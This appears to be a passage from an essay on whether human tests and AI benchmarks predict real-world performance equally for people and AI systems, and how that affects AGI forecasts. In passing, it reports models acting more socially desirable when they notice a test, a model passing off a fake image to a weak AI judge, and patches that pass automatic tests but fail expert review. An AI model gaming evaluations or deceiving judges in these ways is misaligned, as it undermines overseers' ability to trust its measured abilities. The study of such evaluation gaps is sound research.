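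Testers can check one question at a time whether a test works the same way for two groups. They compare test-takers from each group who got the same score on the rest of the test, and see whether one group still does better on the question. Psychologists call such a difference differential item functioning. For example, a mathematics question in difficult English will be harder for someone still learning the language than for a native speaker who is equally good at mathematics.

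The other standard is predictive accuracy. In *Test Bias* (1966, published as a journal article in 1968), Cleary called a test biased against or in favour of a group if it consistently predicts the wrong results for that group's members. Cleary used SAT scores to predict the college grades of Black and white students at three integrated colleges. At two colleges in the east, the lines relating scores to grades did not differ significantly between the groups. At the third, in the southwest, the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, so Cleary concluded that it was slightly biased in their favour.

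We can apply the same method to people and AI systems, with performance at work as the outcome:

performance at work = *a* + *b* × score + *c* × AI + *d* × score × AI

"AI" is 1 for an AI system and 0 for a person, so *a* and *b* describe the line for people, *c* moves the line up or down for AI systems, and *d* changes its slope. If *c* and *d* are both zero, one line fits everyone and the test is unbiased in Cleary's sense. Suppose the line for people is 20 + 0.6 × score, so that a person who scores 80 on a programming test can expect a rating of 68 at work. If AI systems that score 80 get an average rating of 50, the test overpredicts their performance by 18 points, an example of what psychologists call differential prediction.

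The two standards can conflict, as *Values in Psychometrics* explains. Suppose a test is invariant and has a reliability of 0.8 in each group, people average 50, and AI systems average 80. A person and a system both score 65. The person's score is high for a person, so luck probably raised it, and the best estimate of the true score is 50 + 0.8 × 15 = 62. The system's score is low for a system, so the best estimate is 80 − 0.8 × 15 = 68. The system will probably do better at work than the person, although the test works the same way for both groups. With a reliability of 0.98, however, the difference between the estimates falls from 6 points to 0.6, so it hardly matters for a long, automatically scored test.

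### Tests that both people and AI systems have taken

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare giving human tests to an AI to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead.

Sühr and colleagues give an example from a personality questionnaire. Test-takers answer whether they are someone who "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is meant to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the statement had a loading of 0.60 on that trait, which means that open-mindedness accounted for 36 percent of the variation in their answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for about 6 percent. The comparison treats repeated runs of one model like a population of different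 people, which Sühr and colleagues admit is debatable.

A larger study by Meyer and others gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models, according to *GYROval* (2026). Questionnaires of this kind often include opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". Among people, average agreement with the two kinds of statement correlated at −0.69 to −0.82, as it should. Among the models, it correlated at +0.61 to +0.81, so models that agreed more with one kind of statement also agreed more with its opposite. Response habits like this accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9 to 16 percent in people's.

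Scores on such questionnaires also predict behaviour poorly. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested 17 models for sexism, racism and morality and found that the scores did not match the models' behaviour in realistic tasks, and sometimes correlated negatively with it. Models may also notice that they are taking a test. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes research in which models' answers became more socially desirable as the questions went on, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, with larger shifts in more capable models.

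This is strong evidence against using personality questionnaires on AI, but it has limited relevance to AGI. The questionnaires ask test-takers to describe themselves, and it is unclear what a model would be describing. A mathematics problem, by contrast, has a right answer, and a model that finds it has solved the problem regardless of the model's other characteristics.

Tests of ability have a milder form of the same problem. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models and people find roughly the same questions hard, but that the resemblance varies widely between subjects and tests. Where the order of difficulty differs, the test is biased, because some questions favour models and others favour people. It would not be biased just because models found every question easier. Models can also get right answers in unintended ways. *Large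 Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, mentions results in which reasoning models such as o3 matched human accuracy but often relied on shortcut rules.

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, looked directly for biased questions. They had answers from 931 school students who took a 22-question chemistry test, and from over 4,800 applicants who answered the 40 mathematical questions in a university entrance exam. Six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then took each test 20 times. All the questions were multiple choice.

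Students and chatbots had similar average scores on the chemistry test, 71 percent and 76 percent, but they did well on different questions. On a question about conservation of mass, 98 percent of the chatbots' answers were correct, compared with only 48 percent of the students'. On a question about the volumes of gases, the chatbots got 37 percent right and the students 78 percent.

After matching students and chatbots on the rest of the test, Zeinfeld and colleagues flagged ten of the 22 chemistry questions, four as easier for chatbots and six as harder. They also flagged ten of the 40 questions on the entrance exam. To see how often the method raises false alarms, they repeated the analysis 50 times with random groups of students in place of the chatbots. The method never flagged an entrance exam question, but it repeatedly flagged three chemistry questions, including one of the original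 ten. Those three hardly distinguished strong students from weak ones.

Two chemistry experts then examined the flagged questions. The chatbots did well where a clear rule determined the answer, and they avoided traps the test's writers had set for students, such as the idea that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions. They did worse with incomplete diagrams and with phrases that only hint at what to do. One question included the phrase "the volumes were measured under the same conditions", from which a student who knows the subject can infer that the volumes are proportional to the amounts of gas.

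The two versions of each company's chatbot differed greatly in ability, which makes the matching less reliable, and the newest may have seen some of the questions in training. Zeinfeld and colleagues also note that the tests may measure several abilities at once, so two test-takers could reach the same total with different mixtures of abilities. Even if that explains the result, the total is still a poor way to compare people with machines. Every question had an undisputed answer, yet a student and a chatbot with equal scores knew different chemistry.

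It is less clear what to measure instead. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop on AI testing where the organisers asked participants how far they agreed with various provocative statements. The participants showed almost no consensus on what reasoning means in an AI, or on whether AI systems can be said to have it. Olawale Salaudeen, one of the organisers, thinks it possible and perhaps likely that the traits that explain AI behaviour are very different from human ones.

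### Practice on the tasks that a restricted measure keeps

The gaps in the chemistry test favoured chatbots on some questions and students on others, so they partly cancelled out. A measure made only of checkable tasks could consistently favour AI models, because developers train them on tasks of that kind.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the recent progress in mathematics, code and reasoning, where a program can supply a reliable reward. Open-ended writing has no such program, and models trained without one tend to produce fluent text of low quality. Wei's "verifier's law" predicts this pattern.

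Practice then becomes a separate term in the score:

score on checkable tasks = general ability + effect of practice on those tasks

People practise too, but the relationship between their test scores and their work already reflects the usual amount of human practice. Suppose an engineer and an AI would both score 60 based on general ability, but special training adds 20 points to the AI's programming score. Someone who interprets the AI's 80 as they would an engineer's will expect too much of the AI on every task the training didn't improve.

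Practice can also distort comparisons between models. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model on legal questions will raise its average score far more than training it on chemistry, but this does not mean that legal training adds more to its general intelligence.

The size of the bias depends on how much practice on one kind of task improves performance on others. If a thousand hours of practice on programming problems improved a model's research plans as much as its programs, a measure restricted to tasks with agreed scoring would need no correction.

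### How far the practice transfers

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained copies of it on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the reward. Some copies trained on competition mathematics or on questions from many subjects, and a checker compared their final answers with the correct ones. Others were scored by a reward model, a second AI trained on human preferences, which judges a whole response without seeing a correct answer.

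They then tested every copy on mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard). For conversation, an AI judge compared each copy's answers with another model's, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the copy won.

| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
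| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects, answer checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics with checker, then conversation with reward model | 83.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 80.3 |

Practice on mathematics, where answers can be checked, also helped with conversation, where answers have to be judged. It produced 45 percent as much improvement on AlpacaEval 2 as practice on conversation did, and 71 percent as much on Arena-Hard.

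But skill transferred better from conversation to mathematics than the other way. Training on conversation improved mathematics scores 93 percent as much as training on mathematics did. More training on checkable tasks didn't close the gap in conversation. General-Reasoner, which other researchers had trained from the same base model on 46 times as many prompts with an answer checker, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. In this experiment, then, a model that scored about 79 in mathematics could score 30 or 61 in conversation, depending on how it had been trained, and a tester who saw only the mathematics score couldn't tell which.

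The conversation scores come from AI judges, which may favour the same kinds of answers as the reward model. Yin and colleagues had a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compare three of the copies. It gave much lower scores, with 21.9 on AlpacaEval 2 for the copy trained on conversation and 8.9 for the one trained on mathematics, but it ranked the three in the same order. Yin and colleagues don't report its score for the untrained model, so we can't tell how much of the improvement from mathematics would have appeared in its scores. The gap remained when the scoring discounted length and formatting, so longer answers don't explain it. A larger version of the model, with 8 billion parameters instead of 4 billion, showed the same pattern.

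Answering chat prompts is also very different from choosing research projects, and the largest commercial models may transfer skills better than small ones. The experiment is better evidence that the type of training can create a gap between ability on checkable tasks and ability on judged ones than of the size of that gap in any leading model.

An earlier study, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), looked at models that developers had already trained in mathematics. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred their gains to other tasks much better than models trained to imitate worked solutions, which often got worse outside mathematics. This is encouraging for a restricted measure, but a program can score most of the other tasks, such as following precise instructions and answering questions about a text.

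Developers can also train models on tasks whose answers can't be checked. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes training one model to criticise and compare pieces of creative writing, then using its comparisons to reward a second model that writes. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the copy trained on mathematics and then conversation had the highest MATH500 score. It also did slightly better on Arena-Hard than the copy trained on conversation alone, though worse on AlpacaEval 2. As such training spreads, a restricted measure should become less biased, if the AI supplying the rewards judges well. If it judges badly, the second model learns to produce what a poor judge rewards, such as the fake picture of a bathroom that GPT-5.5 passed off on one.

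### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

Two studies by METR compare automatic scores with expert review of the same work. In the earlier one, from August 2025, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed all the developers' tests in 38 percent of attempts, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then examined 15 of the patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was good enough to merge without more work.

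The agent usually got the central logic right in the four patches that passed the tests. But all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each patch. Such problems were nearly as common in patches that passed as in those that failed, so passing the tests was a poor indicator of the quality of the rest of the work, although four patches are too few to be sure. METR suggested that training on automatic rewards could lead to such a gap between test results and overall quality.

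The March 2026 study was much larger, with 296 AI patches, and used four of the projects' own maintainers in place of METR's staff. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: three versions of Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. They addressed 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, all from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Developers changed about 17 lines of code on average for these issues, compared with more than 500 for the 2025 tasks.

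The maintainers reviewed the unlabelled patches on GitHub, much as they would in normal work. They accepted each one or asked for changes, and gave a reason. METR told them to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual. METR counted patches that failed the automatic tests as rejected. To check that this was fair, maintainers looked at a few of these patches, from 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had failed a valid repair.

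Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR corrected for how often they reject good work. It divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, the share of already merged human patches that the maintainers had accepted. For example, if the maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34 percent of issues, its corrected score was 50 percent. After this correction, maintainers' scores were still 24.2 percentage points lower than automatic test scores (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points.

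Some of the rejected patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere in the project or failed to fix the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

METR also examined whether the gap was growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn alone the maintainers' scores rose faster. METR calls this weak evidence that the maintainers' scores are rising more slowly, but the evidence may be even weaker than that.

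All the human patches passed the tests, and the maintainers accepted 68 percent of them. METR's averages imply that the maintainers accepted about 40 percent of the AI patches that passed. This looks like differential prediction, because the same score went with a different acceptance rate depending on whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

The comparison isn't fair to the AI, however, and METR warns against reading it as a contest. The projects had already accepted the human patches in the sample, often after a reviewer had asked for changes. Each model had one attempt and no reviewer comments. Many human first drafts that pass the tests would presumably also need revision. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems.

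A fairer experiment would collect first drafts from people and AI systems for the same issues, keep only those that pass the tests, and give every author the same comments and a second attempt. If maintainers still accepted fewer AI patches, the tests would be biased in Cleary's sense. Testing whether training on automatic rewards caused the bias would also require comparing models that had different amounts of such training.

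Even without that experiment, the two studies give good reason not to assume that a model scoring 60 percent on SWE-bench Verified can resolve 60 percent of a project's issues. They found this gap in programming, where automatic scoring is most established, and for a kind of judgement that engineers make every day. Tasks such as business strategy are harder for a program to check, so there is no obvious reason to expect a smaller gap there.

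### When the bias runs the other way

A restricted measure could also underrate AI if AI systems did better at judged tasks than people with the same scores on checkable tasks.

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* reports that six models, including ChatGPT-o1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, averaged 81 percent on five of these tests, while the human samples averaged 56 percent. Every model scored more than one standard deviation above the human average. The models were strongest on questions about regulating emotions, at 86 percent, and weakest on questions about managing other people's emotions, at 75 percent.

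This difference in averages doesn't yet show a bias. Showing one would require comparing the models with people who match them on programming and mathematics. If such people also scored about 56 percent, a measure restricted to those subjects would underpredict the models' results by 25 points, whereas if they scored 81 percent, it would predict the models' results correctly. The tests also have answer keys, so they measure whether a model recognises a good response to someone's distress rather than whether it can give one. Jung and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that the two abilities go together.

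GDPval comes closer to measuring work that people score by judgment. Claude Opus 4.1 nearly matched the professionals and did best of the models on appearance. Software tests and mathematics problems give no credit for a well-designed document, so a measure restricted to such tasks would miss this strength. But GDPval did not compare AI systems with experts who had the same scores on checkable tests, so it can't show whether the restriction favors AI systems or people overall.

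Even tests with agreed scoring can underrate AI. The chemistry questions with incomplete diagrams were harder for chatbots than for students who did equally well on the rest of the test. A measure with many such questions would make AI look worse at chemistry than it is.

Judged scores can be too favourable for the same reason as checkable ones. When developers reward a model for responses that people prefer, they are training it for the kind of judgement that judged tasks use. It may learn to write answers that impress people in a few minutes but disappoint a client who relies on them for a month. Anyone who adds judged tasks to a measure therefore still has to check whether good ratings predict good work equally well for people and for AI. *From Incremental Validity to Decision Utility*, which is about intelligence tests in schools, adds that testers should run such checks on the particular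 score used to make a decision, because evidence about a total may not hold for its parts.

What a tester needs depends on the claim. A tester can predict which of two AI systems will write better research plans by using a line fitted to other AI systems, without data on people, although the line may need refitting whenever developers change how they train. A tester who claims that a system has reached the level of a human researcher because it scores as well as one on proofs and programs has to use the line for people, and nobody has shown that AI systems fall on that line.

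## What exclusion does to forecasts

Forecasters have a stronger reason than testers to leave out tasks scored by judges. A tester can report that the judges were split, but a question like "Will AGI exist by 2035?" eventually needs a yes or no answer. People who have staked money or a reputation on that answer want a rule that leaves no room for dispute when the question is resolved.

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test. A forecasting contest that paid out on such statements would mostly reward people for predicting what executives will say.

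Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), finds the same gap in the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. Each edition includes predictions for the next twelve months and scores for the previous year's. Of last year's ten predictions, two were scored as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, under the rule that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. The October 2026 edition predicts "AGI 2027" without conditions, so nobody can score it.

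The organisers of a forecasting contest have to specify how an automatic test is run, as well as which test is used. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor to the coloured-grid puzzles, with ARC Prize's standard software. It scored 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. A bet that it would score at least 90 percent would have won or lost depending on the software, which the bet might not have specified.

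### The two Metaculus questions

The forecasting site Metaculus hosts two well-known questions about AGI. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), opened in January 2020. To qualify as "weakly general", a system has to pass four tests: a Turing test equivalent to the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal, the Winograd Schema Challenge (in which the reader works out what a pronoun refers to), the SAT at a set level, and a classic Atari game. All but the Turing test, which needs judges, have agreed scoring.

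The harder question requires a single unified system that can pass a two-hour Turing test, according to the criteria copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Participants can exchange text, images and audio, and the judges are told to make the conversation difficult. The criteria also cover robotics, and Metaculus's administrators have the final say on the Turing test, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*.

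Both questions are almost restricted measures, but not quite, because each relies on one conversation to cover everything that an exam or a program can't score. Judges could use that conversation to ask about research projects or grief, but they could also use it only to look for signs of a machine.

Metaculus has had trouble settling questions of this kind. *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous". In *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, 791 forecasters put the chance at 60 percent, and the question closed without an immediate verdict. Another question has a numerical rule, under which an AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20 percent of the human participants, but the administrators still have to decide whether the test was well designed.

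However, the criterion that needs judges may not be the one that has delayed the answer. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) predicted that the Turing test would be the hardest of the four because only there do people try to make the system fail. But Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick considered three of the four met: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the Winograd challenge by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4. If he is right, the only criterion still delaying the arrival of "weakly general" AI was an Atari game with a clear score, which laboratories may have had little reason to work on.

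### One name, several dates

Both questions were still open in a Metaculus listing from some time after mid-May 2026. The median forecast for the weak question was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029. For the general question, the median was 8 November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Both titles contain "AGI", so readers can get dates about three years apart depending on which question they consult.

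In late October 2025, the median forecast was October 2027 for the weak question and June 2033 for the general one. The general date then moved forward by about two and a half years, while the weak date moved by six weeks. Someone who followed only the weak question would have missed a large change in what forecasters expected.

Definitions of AGI that cover more tasks and set a higher standard can lead to much later forecasts. Lee describes LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) that gave its answers in April and May 2026. LEAP defined AGI as a system that outperforms the top 10 percent of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The panel's median forecast was 2050.

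Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, also defines AGI broadly but expects it within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). He suggests testing whether a system that knows only the physics of 1911 can derive general relativity. Physicists could check the result against Einstein's theory, but this method wouldn't work for a theory that nobody has found yet.

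Shane Legg's latest forecast is for "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Digg reported that on 25 November 2026 Legg put the chance of it before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent. That estimate is for the broad definition and can't be quoted for a measure restricted to checkable tasks. Under Legg's proposed test, a team could disqualify a system by finding an ordinary judged task at which it fails badly. If teams could look only at checkable tasks, every system that passes the full test would still pass and some others would too, so the probability could only stay the same or rise.

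| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report*, as reported by Lee | AGI, without a definition | 2027 |
| Metaculus, weak question | Four tests, one of which needs judges | Median September 2027 |
| Legg | An agent that can do most people's cognitive tasks | 65 percent before 2028 |
| Hassabis, as reported by Kanchwala | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
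| Metaculus, general question | A two-hour Turing test and other criteria, including robotics | Median November 2030 |
| LEAP panel, as reported by Lee | Better than top experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, at limited cost | Median 2050 |

Some of the spread comes from disagreement about the pace of AI, because different people made the forecasts. The two Metaculus dates make a better comparison, since they come from a similar number of forecasters on the same site. But the two questions differ in difficulty as well as in their use of judges, so we can't attribute the three-year gap to judged tasks alone.

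The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term "automated coder" for a milestone narrower than general AI capability. An automated coder is a system that can do an AI laboratory's programming in place of people. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, expects this in 2028. The term makes clear that his forecast is about programming and doesn't extend to tasks such as comforting the bereaved.

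### How the time horizon works

The AI Futures Project has called METR's time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticises the benchmark. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed it because scores on ordinary benchmarks are hard to relate to what AI can do in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

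1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If two people need one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating and correct the results.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

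We can write the curve as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *H*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time, *H* is the time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *H* is two hours and *b* is 1. The agent then has an 80 percent chance at a half-hour task, 50 percent at a two-hour task and 20 percent at an eight-hour task.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not the AI, which is usually several times faster. It also doesn't mean that the agent succeeds on half its attempts at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at one-third, always failed at one-third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are also new to each project, so someone who already knows the code may need much less than two hours to do the same work.

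The time horizon has grown quickly. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. METR's latest update, from 20 November, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

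The speed of the trend depends on the period and the tasks. METR's January estimates give a horizon doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days starting in 2023, and 89 days starting in 2024. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, its horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. METR (2026) later corrected a statistical mistake, which cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent.

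Estimates for long tasks are the least certain. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of these, and the times for the rest are estimates. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. The November update added much longer tasks.

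### Which long tasks get into the set

METR's main set consists of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear success criteria that a program can check. METR lists this among the reasons why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do every job. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and in the study with project maintainers they did worse under human review than under automatic tests.

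In May 2026, critics of the method argued that the restriction is most damaging for long tasks. Short jobs often have clear goals and results that are easy to check, but a month of software work usually involves decisions about what to build and whether the result is good enough. The few month-long jobs that a program can score are therefore atypical, and models do best at them because a model that can check its own progress can keep improving its work.

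An invented example shows how this distorts the horizon. Suppose that 10 percent of the tasks in a benchmark are hard to grade, whatever their length, while in real work the share rises with length:

| | One-hour tasks | 40-hour tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hard to grade, share of real work | 20% | 70% |
| AI's success on tasks that are easy to grade | 95% | 60% |
| AI's success on tasks that are hard to grade | 80% | 20% |
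| Overall success on the benchmark | 93.5% | 56% |
| Overall success in real work | 92% | 32% |

The benchmark is nearly accurate for one-hour tasks but greatly overestimates performance on 40-hour ones. Fitting a curve like METR's to these figures gives a time horizon of about 58 hours on the benchmark and 17 hours in real work.

More generally, the critics argue that if human time captured everything that makes a task hard for AI, it wouldn't matter which two-hour tasks METR chose, because an AI would do equally well at all of them. The bias arises because how hard a task is to grade seems to affect AI success separately from how long the task takes people. Testers could check this by comparing AI success on clean and messy tasks that take people equally long.

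As a remedy, the critics suggest drawing tasks from ordinary work that people have just finished, and letting whoever did the job judge the AI's version. That way, nobody selects tasks for being easy to score. They also suggest recording the combined cost of human and AI labour for each task, since few people will now agree to do weeks of programming without AI just to be timed.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried something similar at Epoch AI in November. Six models attempted tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch's index of capabilities. One organisation's work is a narrow sample, but this result is what we would expect if benchmarks contain too few tasks that are hard to grade.

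Some real work, such as exploratory research and writing strategy documents, is hard to judge even for the person who has just done it. The critics hope to test the skills involved indirectly, through large tasks with clear goals that require setting priorities and managing resources. This might work, but a model with poor judgement may still reach a checkable goal if it gets enough attempts.

### Greenblatt's factor of 20

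In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), published in April 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described giving a model two projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years. The model completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. It often chose badly what to do next and stopped too early, but it could recover from most of its mistakes because it could write tests, run them and fix whatever failed.

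From this and similar demonstrations, Greenblatt estimated that the time horizon on such tasks was about 20 times longer than on METR's set, compared with an earlier expectation of about 4 times, and thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. Greenblatt also raised the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15 percent to just under 30 percent. A footnote gives separate probabilities for two versions of that milestone: 30 percent that a leading laboratory would be better off losing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020, and about 26 percent that losing them would hardly slow it down.

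The factor of 20 compares two sets of checkable tasks, since a program scores METR's tasks too, so it doesn't measure the gap between checkable and judged tasks. Greenblatt points out that the AI often can't run METR's check while it works, so it has to rely on its own judgement until it hands in the work. Greenblatt thinks an AI's ability to check its own work matters much more than whether evaluators can check it afterwards. On tasks drawn at random from AI companies' internal work, which include judged ones, horizons seem to be only two or three times shorter than on METR's set.

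The 20-fold estimate also covers only tasks that need few new ideas. Greenblatt gave the model a hard AI research problem whose results could be verified easily and with few resources, and it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. It mostly adjusted what was already there and was bad at finding better ideas. A restricted measure with many such problems would show a much shorter horizon than one made of software projects.

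Another reply is that easily verified projects tend to be easy to split up and delegate. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A large software project with good tests can be similar. If an AI rebuilds an existing program one feature at a time, with tests for each feature, a year of human work may consist mostly of tasks that each take an afternoon. Greenblatt agrees that much software is like this and that programs whose parts interact closely are harder to build in small steps.

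How much the reply matters depends on the forecast. A company that wants to know how much programming it can hand over to AI doesn't care whether the work was divisible. But someone who reads a horizon of several years as a sign that AI can carry out a several-year plan is mistaking a large quantity of short work for long work. The reply doesn't explain the whole result, because the models did most of the work of dividing the projects and making the parts fit together. To find out how much of the factor of 20 comes from divisibility, testers could compare easily verified projects that split up well with ones that don't, such as debugging a system in which every repair exposes a new fault.

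Greenblatt doesn't define automated research as success at these projects. Most AI research needs expensive experiments or good judgement, and Greenblatt thinks AI's judgement is improving much more slowly than its other abilities. Greenblatt raised the probability because the results suggested that AI was more capable in general than expected and could speed up parts of the research. A forecaster can learn a lot from checkable tasks and still forecast something broader.

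### Turning the gap into a delay

If horizons on all kinds of task double at the same rate, we can convert a gap between them into a delay:

delay = log₂(gap) × doubling time

A factor of 20 is about 4.3 doublings. AI would therefore reach a given horizon on the harder tasks 15 months after reaching it on the easier ones if the doubling time is 3.5 months, or 30 months after if it is 7 months. The factor of 4 that Greenblatt had expected would give delays of only 7 and 14 months at the same doubling times.

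The result changes a lot if the rates differ. Suppose a system has a horizon of 100 hours on the tasks a measure includes and 5 hours on the tasks it excludes. A forecaster wants to know when each horizon will reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

| Doubling time, tasks in the measure | Doubling time, tasks left out | Months until 2,000 hours, in the measure | Months until 2,000 hours, left out | Delay in months |
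|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| 7 | 7 | 30 | 61 | 30 |
| 3.5 | 7 | 15 | 61 | 45 |
| 3.5 | 2.5 | 15 | 22 | 6 |

In the third row the gap widens from 20 to about 90 by the time the measured tasks reach 2,000 hours, so a correction based on today's gap would be far too small. A more distant target would also make the delay longer. Greenblatt's impressions fit this row best. Greenblatt thinks that, outside the subjects in which models get heavy training with automatic rewards, judgement improves mostly through pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Greenblatt also thinks pretraining advances two to three times more slowly than AI overall. The fourth row isn't absurd, though, because Greenblatt expected unusually fast pretraining progress in 2026, and the new methods for training models on judged tasks could also help.

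A constant doubling time is an assumption. Greenblatt believes that on easily verified projects each doubling already comes faster than the last, because an AI that can notice and fix its mistakes has no obvious point at which it must stop. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, multiplying task length by a given factor raised difficulty by about the same amount each time. The small difference in difficulty between short tasks thus distorts the early part of the trend more than the recent part, but nobody knows whether the regular relationship between length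 and difficulty continues for tasks that take months.

### A date too early, a date too late, and progress nobody sees

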